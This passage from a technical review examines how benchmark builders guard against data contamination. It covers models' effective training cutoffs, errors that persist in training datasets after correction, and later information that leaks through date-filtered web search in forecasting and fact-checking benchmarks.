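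The cutoffs are a bigger worry than the preprints. Alibaba released one of the two models, Qwen2.5-72B, in September 2024. Under the stricter standard that a paper is new only if it came out after the model's release, papers from the first eight months of 2024 may not be new to it, even those without preprints.

### SoundnessBench and its ICLR 2026 split

A builder who needs more papers than the date rule allows can keep the old ones and use the new ones as a check. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in testing whether models can tell a sound research plan from a flawed one before anyone runs the experiments. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the hypothesis and planned experiments, without the results, from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. It labels a proposal high-soundness if the reviewers' soundness scores average 3 or more and low-soundness if they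 average 2 or less, and excludes the papers in between. This leaves 1,099 proposals, of which 641 are high-soundness and 458 are low-soundness.

With a standard prompt, the twelve models that Ho and colleagues tested wrongly classified an average of 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals as sound. But many of the papers and reviews had been online for years when developers trained these models. In appendix B.7, Ho and colleagues give three reasons to think contamination does not explain the result.

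They first argue that a model that remembered the reviewers' verdicts would recognise the weak proposals and reject them, so the rate of false approvals should be even higher without contamination. This is convincing for memory of the reviews but less so for memory of the papers, because authors present their own work favourably, and a model that recalls a paper's claims of success might approve the plan for that reason. The argument also doesn't address whether memory could have helped the models approve the high-soundness proposals, which they did 91.8% of the time.

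The other two controls are measurements. In one, Ho and colleagues used only proposals from ICLR 2026 and only models with documented cutoffs before September 2025. In the other, they used the full dataset but masked the names of methods and frameworks and other phrases that identify a paper. The models never received the titles.

| Proposals that models called sound | Full dataset | ICLR 2026 only | Names masked |
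|---|---|---|---|
| Low soundness | 73.88% | 77.47% | 74.99% |
| High soundness | 91.86% | 92.23% | 91.42% |

The ICLR 2026 column is the strongest evidence in the appendix. If their stated cutoffs are right, the models in it could not have learned the reviews, but their assessments were still much too generous, so memory of the verdicts can't explain the optimism.

It is harder to judge whether memory affected the results on the older papers. Ho and colleagues describe the optimism as largely stable across the two sets, but the full dataset includes the 2026 proposals, so the comparison understates any difference between older and newer ones. Their breakdown by year gives false approval rates of 67.2% for 2022, 79.6% for 2023, 70.2% for 2024, 68.4% for 2025 and 78.3% for 2026. Three of the four older years are 8 to 11 points below 2026. This would be expected if models remembered some of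 the older verdicts, but 2023 does not fit, and the proposals themselves may differ from year to year. The comparison may also mix two groups of models, because the full-dataset figures are supposed to describe only the models with early cutoffs but are nearly identical to the averages for all twelve.

The split also protects less against leakage of the papers than of the reviews. About a fifth of the ICLR 2026 submissions that Parsa and Rezaei checked were on arXiv before submission, so the models may well have read some of the papers. A "documented" cutoff can also be ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the twelve models, has training data up to August 2025 according to Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, but up to January 2026 according to Anthropic's developer documentation. It qualifies for the split only under the earlier date. Ho and colleagues promise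 to publish the source of each cutoff with the data.

Masking the names changed the results by about one point, so models were probably not recognising papers by name. They could still recognise a paper by its wording, which the extraction keeps almost unchanged, or by an unusual combination of datasets and baselines, which can identify a paper as well as its name does.

Ho and colleagues call the split "a reduced-contamination-risk analysis rather than a contamination-free benchmark" and recommend private or regularly updated versions.

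The models may also have judged proposals extracted from revised papers rather than from the versions reviewers read. Ho and colleagues write that they processed 35,209 "initial" ICLR submissions, but their description of how they collected the papers gives no rule for choosing among revisions of a PDF, and Lu warns that OpenReview may no longer have the initial files for 2024 and 2025. Suppose reviewers marked a paper down because it lacked a baseline, and the authors then added one. A proposal extracted from the revised file would include the baseline, and a model that called it sound would be counted as wrong. Revised files could therefore make the models look more optimistic than they are. Ho and colleagues check every extraction against its PDF, but this check wouldn't show whether the PDF is the version reviewers read.

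To check for this problem, twelve machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same extracted text that the models received. The models falsely approved 64.8% of the unsound proposals when measured against these judgements and 65.3% when measured against the reviewers' scores for the same 327, so revised files do not seem to explain the false approvals.

### The price of using new papers

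The date rule reduces the number of papers available. Xi and colleagues obtained 623, about a fifth of those ICML accepted in 2025, partly because they also needed the source files. They then removed errors that were too easy and files that would not compile, which left 448 papers with errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 with errors by GPT 5.

New papers also come with little evidence of their quality. FLAWS needs papers without serious mistakes because a model gets no credit for reporting a genuine one. Xi and colleagues rely on ICML's acceptance of the papers, but acknowledge that reviewers miss major errors. Failed replications and corrections would be better evidence, but they take years to appear. Collecting real errors for a benchmark takes even longer. Xi and colleagues mention a benchmark by Son and colleagues with 91 errors in 83 papers, drawn from withdrawn preprints and critical comments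 after publication. By the time a paper has that kind of record, most current models could have been trained on it.

This conflict is acute for anyone repeating FLAWS with today's models. If a model's cutoff is June 2026, the papers must have become public in July 2026 or later. Most ICML 2026 papers were probably online before then, because the conference was in July. ICLR 2027 submissions are recent enough if they had no preprint before July, but ICLR has not yet decided which to accept.

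FLAWS is constructed automatically, so it can be rebuilt from newer papers, but the scores of two editions would not be comparable. To remove easy errors, FLAWS has the model that inserted an error also look for it, and keeps the error only if that model fails to find it. After all the filters for easy errors, 39% of the errors inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro remained, but only 7% of those inserted by GPT 5. The errors left by a stronger model would probably be harder, so scores could fall between editions even if the tested models had improved.

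The alternative is to keep the old papers and test only old models, which works while those models are available. Anyone can store an open-weight model, but developers withdraw closed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the models in SoundnessBench whose stated cutoff is early enough for the ICLR 2026 split, and Anthropic guarantees access to it only until 5 February 2027.

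## What Wikipedia and Common Crawl show about training cutoffs

All these date rules compare a document's date with a model's training cutoff. But most of the training data are older than the cutoff, and they can include many versions of a page that people keep editing. A model with a 2023 cutoff may reflect an article mainly as it stood in 2019. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version that a model reflects most closely, and a way to measure it without access to the training data.

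### Finding the version a model predicts best

Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well a model predicts each version. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

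perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

N is the number of tokens. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each 1/5 has a perplexity of 5, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose that until 2020 an article said someone "is" a club's manager, and afterwards it said "was". A model trained mostly on the older text will give "is" the higher probability, and its perplexity will be lower on the older version.

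For each month, Cheng and colleagues averaged the perplexity over the articles, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. The low point is often broad, so they advise treating the cutoff as a range of dates. Samples of only 100 articles gave consistent results.

For some models, the month whose Wikipedia articles they predict best matches the developers' records. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo were trained on the Pile, a public dataset whose copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2020, and all three predict the March 2020 articles best. For other models, the two dates are years apart. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model predicts versions from mid-2019 best. OLMo's training data also included a copy from March 2023, but its best-predicted month is in early 2020. Falcon-RW's web data runs to February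 2023, but its best-predicted month is around January 2020.

Cheng and colleagues also tried *New York Times* articles, using different articles for each month. They tested only models whose web data end in 2020, and perplexity rose in early 2020, about when it should. The large gaps therefore seem to arise with documents that exist in many versions. Preprints fall between those documents and news articles, since most have only a few versions.

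### Old copies in new crawls

To explain the gaps, Cheng and colleagues searched several open training datasets, nearly four trillion tokens in all, for copies of the Wikipedia articles. They counted a text as a copy if it differed from some monthly version by less than 20% of its length, and assigned each copy to the month whose version it most resembled.

In RedPajama's data, over 80% of the copies matched versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, an organisation that repeatedly copies a large part of the public web and releases each batch publicly. A batch's date is when the crawler visited a page, but the text on the page can be much older. Cheng and colleagues found that a 2023 batch contains many Wikipedia articles in versions going back to 2016, some of them on other websites that had republished the articles. Falcon-RW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site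 from their data, but Wikipedia articles still got in through such sites.

The other cause is imperfect removal of duplicates. Developers try to delete repeated text before training, but their filters can miss copies with trivial differences. Cheng and colleagues found two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers, and two on Natalie Portman that differed only in spacing. RedPajama's web data contained ten identical copies of an article on Adam Sandler.

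Successful deduplication can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile's developers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained on the Pile without duplicates, the sharp low point at March 2020 was gone and the effective cutoff was earlier, because the repeated copy no longer outweighed older copies from the web.

### Models from 2024 and later

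The gap has not closed since. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) read the effective cutoffs of eight models from the charts in *Dated Data* and applied that paper's method to five newer models. They compared the method with their own verb-tense test, which gives a model the opening "In 2015 there", varies the year, and finds the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" is a more probable next word than "was" or "were".

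| Model | Training cutoff | Best-predicted Wikipedia version | Gap in months | Year from verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 6 | 2019 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 36 | 2022 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 48 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 37 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 | 2022 |
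| Llama 3.1-8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 | 2022 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 63 | 2024 |

Across all thirteen models, the Wikipedia date differed from the training cutoff by an average of 2.71 years, and the verb-tense year by 0.85 years. Van Adrichem and colleagues fairly present this as an improvement in estimating the cutoff, but the Wikipedia date measures the age of the Wikipedia copy in the training data. GPT-J's six-month difference therefore counts as an error here, even though its Wikipedia copy really was six months older than the cutoff.

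The Wikipedia dates are also imprecise. The two sizes of Llama 3.2 have the same cutoff, but their effective cutoffs are 18 months apart. It is therefore risky to rely on the exact months in the table, though gaps of four or five years are still informative.

### Errors that outlive their correction

Wikipedia articles change mostly because the world does. Official corrections are a harder case, because the old version is wrong and an institution has said so. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked for such errors in four public datasets, writing down the method and predictions for each step in advance.

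The most extreme result concerns EU law. The EU corrects mistakes in its acts by publishing corrigenda. For example, the French text of a 2002 directive required certain records to be kept for "at least one year", and a correction changed this to two years. In EurlexResources, a dataset for training legal models, 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors (95.5%) remained uncorrected. In a random sample of 100 of these, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable category, and excluding it reduces the count to 20.

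The cause here is simpler than with Wikipedia. The dataset contains the acts as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda in the files checked. But the errors have also spread across the web. Gracia searched for 1,764 errors in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web text, and confirmed copies of at least 124. Of those, 113 were on sites outside the EU's own.

Training data can also include a scientific paper without the notice that a journal has retracted it. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used for training, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. If a benchmark uses later criticism or withdrawal as its answer key, peS2o would often contain the paper but not the answer. A model trained on peS2o may still have learned the answer from other data.

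Gracia then asked five models 59 questions whose answers depend on whether one uses the original or the corrected legal text. In 57% of the 295 answers, the models gave neither version. Of the other 127 answers, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous original. The 95% interval for that share is 31% to 60%, so the models may have done no better than chance at choosing between the two versions.

In another test, the models were given both versions and had to pick the one that applies. Without labels they chose correctly 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When each version carried its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the corrigendum, those four were right in 99–100% of cases, and the smallest model, Mistral 7B, in 65%. The labelled test is easy because the label gives the answer away, but the result suggests that the models lacked a way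 to tell which version was newer.

The study establishes that the errors persist in datasets like these, but not that they cause the models' wrong answers. Gracia tested whether models learn the errors from such data by comparing a model trained on legal text with the general model it was built from. The legal model did not prefer the erroneous versions any more often (53.0% against 54.6%). One AI model, Claude, did almost all of the reading and classifying, and a law student checked only a few examples. Gracia also co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool.

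### Several versions in one model

A date check usually assigns each document a single date. But a model may have been trained on both old and new versions of the same document, and giving it the right version during the test does not undo its training on the others.

Suppose a paper has a draft from June, a submitted version from September and a final version from February. The training data contains copies of the June text from thirty websites, but only one page with the final version. A perplexity test would probably give June as the effective cutoff. But the model may have learned about a control experiment that first appears in the final version. If it then reviews the September version and points out that this experiment is missing, it will seem to have noticed the gap through its own analysis.

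An early effective cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to test on later documents. Later versions may be rare in the training data, which makes the model less likely to have memorised them, but they can still be present. RedPajama is the clearest example. The Wikipedia versions it predicts best are from mid-2019, but its developers trained it on a full copy from March 2023. A benchmark builder who relied on the effective cutoff and tested RedPajama on edits from 2021 would be testing it on text from its own training data.

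OLMo2-7B's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is in 2018, but its use of verb tenses fits 2024, so it must have learned from a good deal of much newer text. Outdated answers also don't prove that a model lacks newer knowledge. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo2 models who most recently held various titles, such as host of the Olympics. Before instruction training, the models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of prompts and an older one for 81%.

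### What a developer's date covers

When a developer gives separate dates for reliable knowledge and training data, a benchmark builder can easily use the wrong one. The comparison table on Anthropic's page for Claude Fable 5.1 lists only the reliable-knowledge date for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025, but that model's training data run to July 2025, according to Anthropic's help page. A builder who copies the date from the table will start the time window five months too early. Anthropic's October 2026 overview of its models gives one date, June 2026, for all four current models and refers readers to another page for the two separate dates.

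Even the later date may cover only part of the training data. Anthropic's description of the Claude 4 data, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, gives March 2025 as the date of the public web text but no date for the data from third parties, contractors, users and Anthropic itself. Anthropic's (2026) Transparency Hub summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions synthetic data from other models and "substantial post-training", the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, without dating them separately. If the model that wrote the synthetic data had a later cutoff, its text could contain later facts.

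A late training stage can matter even if it is small. OLMo2's developers trained it first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, curated one. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the second stage moved the year implied by verb tense from 2021 to 2023 in the 1B model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7B model. Both stages were part of pretraining, so this isn't direct evidence about post-training.

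Benchmark builders differ in how much they trust these dates. *ECP-Bench* (2026), which tests models on promoting films and other entertainment, uses only content released from 1 January 2026, because the latest cutoff among its models is December 2025. It concludes that no model "could have memorized the evaluation content", although the dates it gives for two of them are explicitly pretraining cutoffs, which don't cover post-training data. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) also uses studies published after the latest stated cutoff, but its wording is better to copy, because it warns that this cannot rule out exposure through post-training data.

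### Testing a stated cutoff

Outsiders can test a stated cutoff by asking a model about dated events. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the quality of a model's answers dropped. Some models had more than one such date. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two drops may reflect separate training stages. The last drop is harder to interpret because the model declined 95% of the questions about the final period, and a model can decline to answer questions about events covered in its training data. The web data for Claude 4 ran about three months past that drop.

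Asking a model for its cutoff is much less reliable. Grok 4's answer was November 2023, a year earlier than its developer states. The answer from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was September 2021, although its answers remain accurate for material dated up to September 2023. Pęzik and colleagues list its official cutoff as July 2024.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, on subjects such as interest rates and share prices. It fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy and reported the first month in which the curve reaches its final low level, so accuracy for the month before is still above that level. Four older models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so harder questions in later months cannot explain the drops. The table compares the reported month with the developers'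 cutoff dates. The developer's date for Qwen3.8 comes from *BioStudyBench* because *FinCutBench* lists none.

| Model | Developer's date | First month at the low level | Range when resampling the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
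| Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 | March 2026 | February to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable), July 2025 (training data) | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

A low score for a given month does not guarantee that a model's training data end before it. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 37.0% in January 2025 to 27.2% in February and then stayed low, but Anthropic says its training data continue until July, so the questions failed to detect five months of data.

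Evidence that a model learned facts from after its stated cutoff is more informative, because it could hardly have learned unpredictable facts from after its training data ends. GPT-6 Astra's curve is still above its low level in May 2026, a month after the stated cutoff. Some facts may have been public before the month to which Li, Wan and colleagues assigned them, which could explain a one-month difference. That explanation is less plausible for Qwen3.8, which seems to have learned facts from up to five months after its stated cutoff.

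This inference works only if the model could not have guessed the answers. Li, Karim and Gensbigler gave GPT-6 Sol the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers published after its cutoff. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but matched the direction and significance of 83% of those that were not null results. A model can therefore score well on new papers by guessing, so a test of its cutoff needs questions whose answers are hard to predict. Pęzik and colleagues rejected about four fifths of their candidate questions, many because the answers were too predictable.

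These measurements also apply only to the model as it was when tested. Developers can update a model on their own servers without changing its name, so Li, Wan and colleagues recorded that they tested GPT-6 Astra from 22 to 25 October 2026.

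## Web pages filtered by date in forecasting and fact-checking

Even a model with an early training cutoff can pick up later information during the test if it can search the web. Forecasting benchmarks often allow searches because human forecasters read the news first. Many builders set an ordinary search engine's date filter to the as-of date and assume that the pages it returns contain nothing newer.

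### An audit of two search engines

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested this assumption on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each question, then ran the queries through Google and DuckDuckGo with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They collected 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

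OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then scored each page's leakage from 0 to 4, given the question, the outcome, the as-of date and the page's text. About a third of the pages from each engine contained some information from after the as-of date. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at a given score or higher.

| Score | Later information on the page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
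| 0 | none, or irrelevant to the question | – | – |
| 1 | on the topic, but no help | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | a major signal, or part of the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | the answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Counting questions makes sense because a single page can reveal the outcome. But it also makes the results sensitive to the judge's mistakes, since one wrongly scored page in a hundred is enough to move a question into a higher row.

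To check the judge, two annotators scored 134 pages on the same scale. With 0 and 1 counted as one category, the judge's scores matched theirs on 76.1% of the pages. The judge gave 23 pages a 4, meaning that the page revealed the answer. The annotators gave 18 of these a 4 and the other five a 3, so they found at least a major leak in all 23.

The 3s are less certain. The judge gave a 3 to one of the 68 pages that the annotators had scored 0 or 1, and to six of the 19 they had scored 2. At 100 pages per question, a 1% error rate would falsely flag 63% of the questions that have no major leak. The annotators' pages were not a random sample, so the error rate on ordinary pages could be much lower. Still, the 71% and 81% are less reliable than the 41% and 55%.

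### How later information gets past the filter

Paleka and colleagues had warned that pages might have been updated and that newer material might appear around old articles. El Lahib and colleagues found both problems. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile-launch database that first appeared in 2017, and its editors had kept adding launches through 2023.

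For the same question, the search also returned a 2016 article. Its main text contained no later information, but a list of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

Another cause is that the dates on a page can be wrong. One page listed its last update as 2020 but stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, which answered a 2021 question about whether NATO would gain a member before 2024. A benchmark builder who checked the search results against the dates on the pages would still have kept that page.

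A page can also leak the answer by omitting something. For a question from October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline mentions no war, so a reader can infer that there was none. El Lahib and colleagues never scored such an omission above 3. A simple check of the page's address would have caught this leak, because the address contains the page's year and month, June 2025.

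Leakage was lower for more recent questions. On Google, the share of pages with later information was about 46% for questions opened in 2021 and 2022, 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025. On DuckDuckGo, it fell from 47.1% for 2021 to 27.7% for 2025. This decline is consistent with pages being updated over time. Choosing recent questions therefore reduces leakage, but more than a quarter of the pages still contain later information.

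### What the leaks did to forecasts

To see whether the leaks mattered, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its training data ended. Google had returned at least one page containing the answer to each question. The model received different groups of pages in different runs.

| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
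| None | – | 0.244 |
| Score 0 only | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The model did no better with clean pages than with no pages, and hardly better than answering 50% to every question. Its Brier score fell by more than half when it had a handful of strongly leaking pages. Pages scored 3 helped even when other pages already contained the answer, perhaps because the model could check one page against another.

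An ordinary backtest would probably show a smaller effect. All 93 of these cases had an answer to find, and a real search returns clean and leaking pages together, which El Lahib and colleagues did not test. If only the 41% of questions with a direct answer benefited, and all by as much as these did, the average over all questions would improve by about 0.055, which is still enough to reorder many rankings.

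El Lahib and colleagues also acknowledge a limit: the same model was both judge and forecaster, and may misread a page the same way in both roles. Suppose an article from before the as-of date makes a strong case that a parliament will pass a bill, and the bill later passes. The judge, which has access to the outcome, could mistake the article for a report of the vote. The page would then count as leaking, and the forecaster would do well with it, although nothing had leaked. The judge is less likely to make this mistake with an article that predicted the wrong outcome, so such errors would make leakage look more helpful than it is.

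The judge may also have missed some leaks, because it saw only selected passages from long pages.

### Finding the date of a page

Fact-checking benchmarks pair a claim with a verdict and with web pages as evidence, but some of those pages may be newer than the claim. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts with this claim in April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, after the laboratory-leak idea had gained serious attention. A system that judges the claim as of April 2020 should not have access to the 2021 debate.

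Lu and Setiawan studied AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims checked by professional fact-checkers, and QuanTemp++, a benchmark of claims about numbers. Neither benchmark gives a publication date for every page, so Lu and Setiawan tried to recover the dates. They opened each page at its original address, or in the Internet Archive if that failed, and looked for the most reliable date. The table lists the date signals for AVeriTeC from most to least reliable.

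| Best available signal | Pieces of evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the page's address | 533 | 9.6% |
| Publication date in the page's metadata | 1,603 | 28.8% |
| Other date in the metadata | 96 | 1.7% |
| Archive timestamp only | 2,252 | 40.5% |
| None | 1,081 | 19.4% |

An archived page's address includes the date of the copy, so they removed that part first. Otherwise a program would extract it as the publication date.

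For 40.5% of the evidence, the only date is the archive timestamp, which gives the latest possible publication date. Lu and Setiawan therefore kept such evidence only if the archive had saved it by the date of the claim. Of the 1,337 claims with some usable evidence, only 27 relied solely on evidence dated this way.

When a page showed several dates of the same kind, Lu and Setiawan used the earliest, so a page published before the claim and updated after it would pass the date filter, just like the missile database.

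### Results for later evidence and for memory

Lu and Setiawan had Qwen3-14B decide whether 2,513 AVeriTeC claims were true or false. Its accuracy was 75.3% without evidence, 78.2% with up to five pieces of evidence dated before the claim, and 84.4% when the evidence could have any date. Removing the date limit therefore raised accuracy by 6.3 points, calculated before rounding.

Much of that gain came from the model having any evidence to read, not from hindsight. For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan found no evidence that they could date to before the claim, so the model had nothing to read in the restricted test. Lifting the restriction raised accuracy by 9.0 points on these claims and by 3.1 points on the other 46%, where the model had evidence in both tests.

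Even the 3.1-point difference may come partly from missing dates. The restriction removed 68% of the evidence the model would otherwise have received, but only 7.7% of that evidence had a trustworthy date after the claim. The rest of the removed evidence had a late archive timestamp or no date at all, and some of it was probably old enough to keep. Lu and Setiawan therefore call 3.1 points an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. That is reasonable for undated pages, but pages updated after the claim could have leaked into the restricted test and made the difference too small.

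On QuanTemp++, the date restriction changed accuracy by only 0.05 points. In the unrestricted test, 91% of the evidence already met the restriction, and for 70% of the claims the model received exactly the same pages in both tests. Little of this benchmark's evidence dates from after the claims, so the result doesn't show whether the model would ignore later evidence if it received any.

Lu and Setiawan also measured the leak through training. They gave Qwen3-14B AVeriTeC claims without evidence, first as written and then with placeholders for the names of people, places and other entities. They reasoned that hiding the names should change little if the model was judging the content of the claims. With the names hidden, the share of true claims that the model labelled true fell from 42.1% to 13.1%. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because 68% of the claims were false and the model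 now labelled about nine in ten false. For example, it labelled the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as true with certainty, then labelled the same claim as false with equal certainty once the names and the date were removed.

Removing the names also removes information that a model with no memory of the events would need. As a control, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training data end in 2017, before almost all the claims. Unlike Qwen3-14B, it recognised more of the true claims when the names were missing. Lu and Setiawan conclude that memory explains most of Qwen3-14B's drop. The control is weak because GPT-2-XL was right on 60.6% of the claims, fewer than if it had always answered "false". Its result is therefore a poor guide to how a capable model without the memories would behave.

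### Frozen copies of the web

Lu and Setiawan could not find a publication date for about 60% of AVeriTeC's evidence, so it seems better to save pages when they are new. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, does this for the benchmark introduced in *Bench to the Future* (Wildman et al., 2025) and describes the procedure in *Backtesting with LLMs*. Before a question's outcome is known, research agents collect whatever they can find about the question, typically 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses, and the company stores the text. Later, the agent being tested searches this stored text and has no internet access.

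A frozen snapshot of this kind prevents most of the leaks that El Lahib and colleagues found. Nobody can update a stored page, and its sidebar was saved at the same time as its text. An incorrect date on the page does no harm either, because the builder knows when the copy was made.

The copy of each page must still be made no later than the as-of date. FutureSearch says the pages in the third edition, BTF-3, were crawled before each question resolved. This keeps out the outcome, but a page crawled after the as-of date could still contain news from after that date. The builder can prevent this by setting the as-of date to the day of the crawl or later.

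Builders also have to plan snapshots ahead, because they can't make one of last spring today. Like any dataset with fixed dates, a snapshot becomes outdated as newer models come out. *Bench to the Future* had about 150 questions and 1.5 million addresses. BTF-3 has 2,386 questions according to FutureSearch's evaluation page, but 1,907 according to its research page and Epoch AI's *BTF-3*.

A snapshot also limits an agent to what the builder collected. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) criticises snapshots for this and uses filtered live search instead. *FutureSim* (2026) has the same limit. Its agents use a collection of news articles stored in folders by date, and can read only those published on or before the simulated day.

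### When a live search engine ranks old pages

The order of search results can leak later information even when every page returned predates the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with the filter set to before 2020. Results related to the United States ranked highly, although the date became famous only with the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The pages may all have been written before 2020, but the ranking seems to reflect what people found important later.

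Search rankings that reflect later events can help a forecaster. Suppose dozens of articles from one spring describe a bank as healthy and one obscure article warns that it may fail. If the bank fails in the summer, people will link to the warning, and a search engine may then rank it first. An agent that sees the warning at the top of its results gets a useful hint about the outcome, even though the article itself is legitimate evidence.

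*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that the search tool in the second edition of *Bench to the Future* ranked results with a live Google search, then removed pages outside the snapshot. The ranking could therefore reflect later events, a possible leak that FutureSearch acknowledged. Paleka and colleagues doubt that filters can fix this kind of leak, because it does not come from any individual page.

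Wang, Wang and Deng avoid the live search ranking in their own benchmark, *FABench*, which has 287 questions and an as-of date of 1 July 2026. Its archive holds about 20 million English news pages that Common Crawl had captured by then, and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last revision before that date. The search tool ranks pages by how well their words match the query, and it uses only the archive to calculate how common each word is. Later events therefore can't affect the order, and the same query always gives the same results.

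The news pages were not collected for particular questions, so this archive can also be used for questions written later. The Wikipedia articles are a small exception. Wang, Wang and Deng chose them while writing the questions, based on topics mentioned in the questions and their sources, and they could already see the outcomes of some questions when they wrote them. The choice of articles could therefore reflect a little hindsight, so their claim that the archive cannot leak is slightly too strong.

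*FABench* also offers live web search with a stricter check than a date filter. After Google's filter has narrowed the results, a language model checks whether each page's text was public before the as-of date. The agent never sees pages with later information or unclear timing, or Google's own titles and summaries. In the tests with web search alone, this check removed 16.0% of 302,561 pages.

The reviewer sees neither the question nor the answer, which avoids the bias that may have affected El Lahib and colleagues' judge. Wang, Wang and Deng report that the filter in *Agentic Time Machine* sees the answer and once withheld a genuine forecast of an award nomination because the forecast was correct. Removing correct forecasts makes a question artificially hard.

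To check the reviewer, Wang, Wang and Deng had the same model review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning. Only 14 pages that passed the first time failed the second time because they contained later information. This shows that the reviewer is consistent, but the same model can miss a leak both times.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's results, converted to Brier scores, were 0.214 without search, 0.183 with the archive and 0.172 with the screened web. Most of the improvement therefore came from old news pages, whereas El Lahib and colleagues found that clean pages did not help. The further gain of 0.011 could come from leaks that the reviewer missed or from legitimate pages that the archive lacks. All eight models did slightly better with the screened web than with the archive, though for seven of them the difference was within sampling error. The effect of leakage could be somewhat larger than these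 differences, because an agent that searches only the web also misses some useful pages from the archive.

### When an audit finds no violations

Many researchers search the live web instead of building an archive, then audit the results. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *LEAP* for a method that combines pieces of evidence into a forecast. They compared the timestamp of every retrieved page with the as-of date and searched the text for phrases that suggested the outcome was already known. They found no violations and no suspected leaks.

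The first check shows that no page had a recorded timestamp after the as-of date. If the search tool selected pages by those same timestamps, this result was guaranteed. The missile database, the article with the newer sidebar and the page about Finland could all pass because each had an old date.

The phrase search can catch some of these, but its value depends on what share of leaks it finds, which Chen and colleagues do not report. Recognising a leak from its wording is hard. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that a date later than the as-of date may refer to an event that someone has observed, which is a leak, or to one that was only scheduled. A leak may also contain no suspicious phrase, as when a new row is added to a table of missile launches.

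El Lahib and colleagues' audit found later information in about a third of pages, while Chen and colleagues' audit found no leaks. Chen and colleagues may have had a much better search tool, or their audit may have missed leaks. A benchmark builder can check how well an audit detects leaks by planting pages with known leaks among the search results and counting how many it catches. El Lahib and colleagues' judge gave the top score to 18 of the 21 pages on which the annotators had found a direct answer.

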